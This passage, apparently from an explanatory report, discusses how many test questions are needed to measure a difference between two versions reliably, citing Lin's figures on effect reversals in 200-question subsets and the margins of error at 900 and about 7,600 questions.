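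Such a test would need many questions. Lin found that random subsets of 200 questions reversed a measured effect's direction in 35.8% of draws. With 900 questions, the margin of error was still about 2.9 points. A one-point margin would take about 7,600 questions if the two versions disagreed as often as those in that comparison, and fewer if moving experts between frames changed fewer answers.
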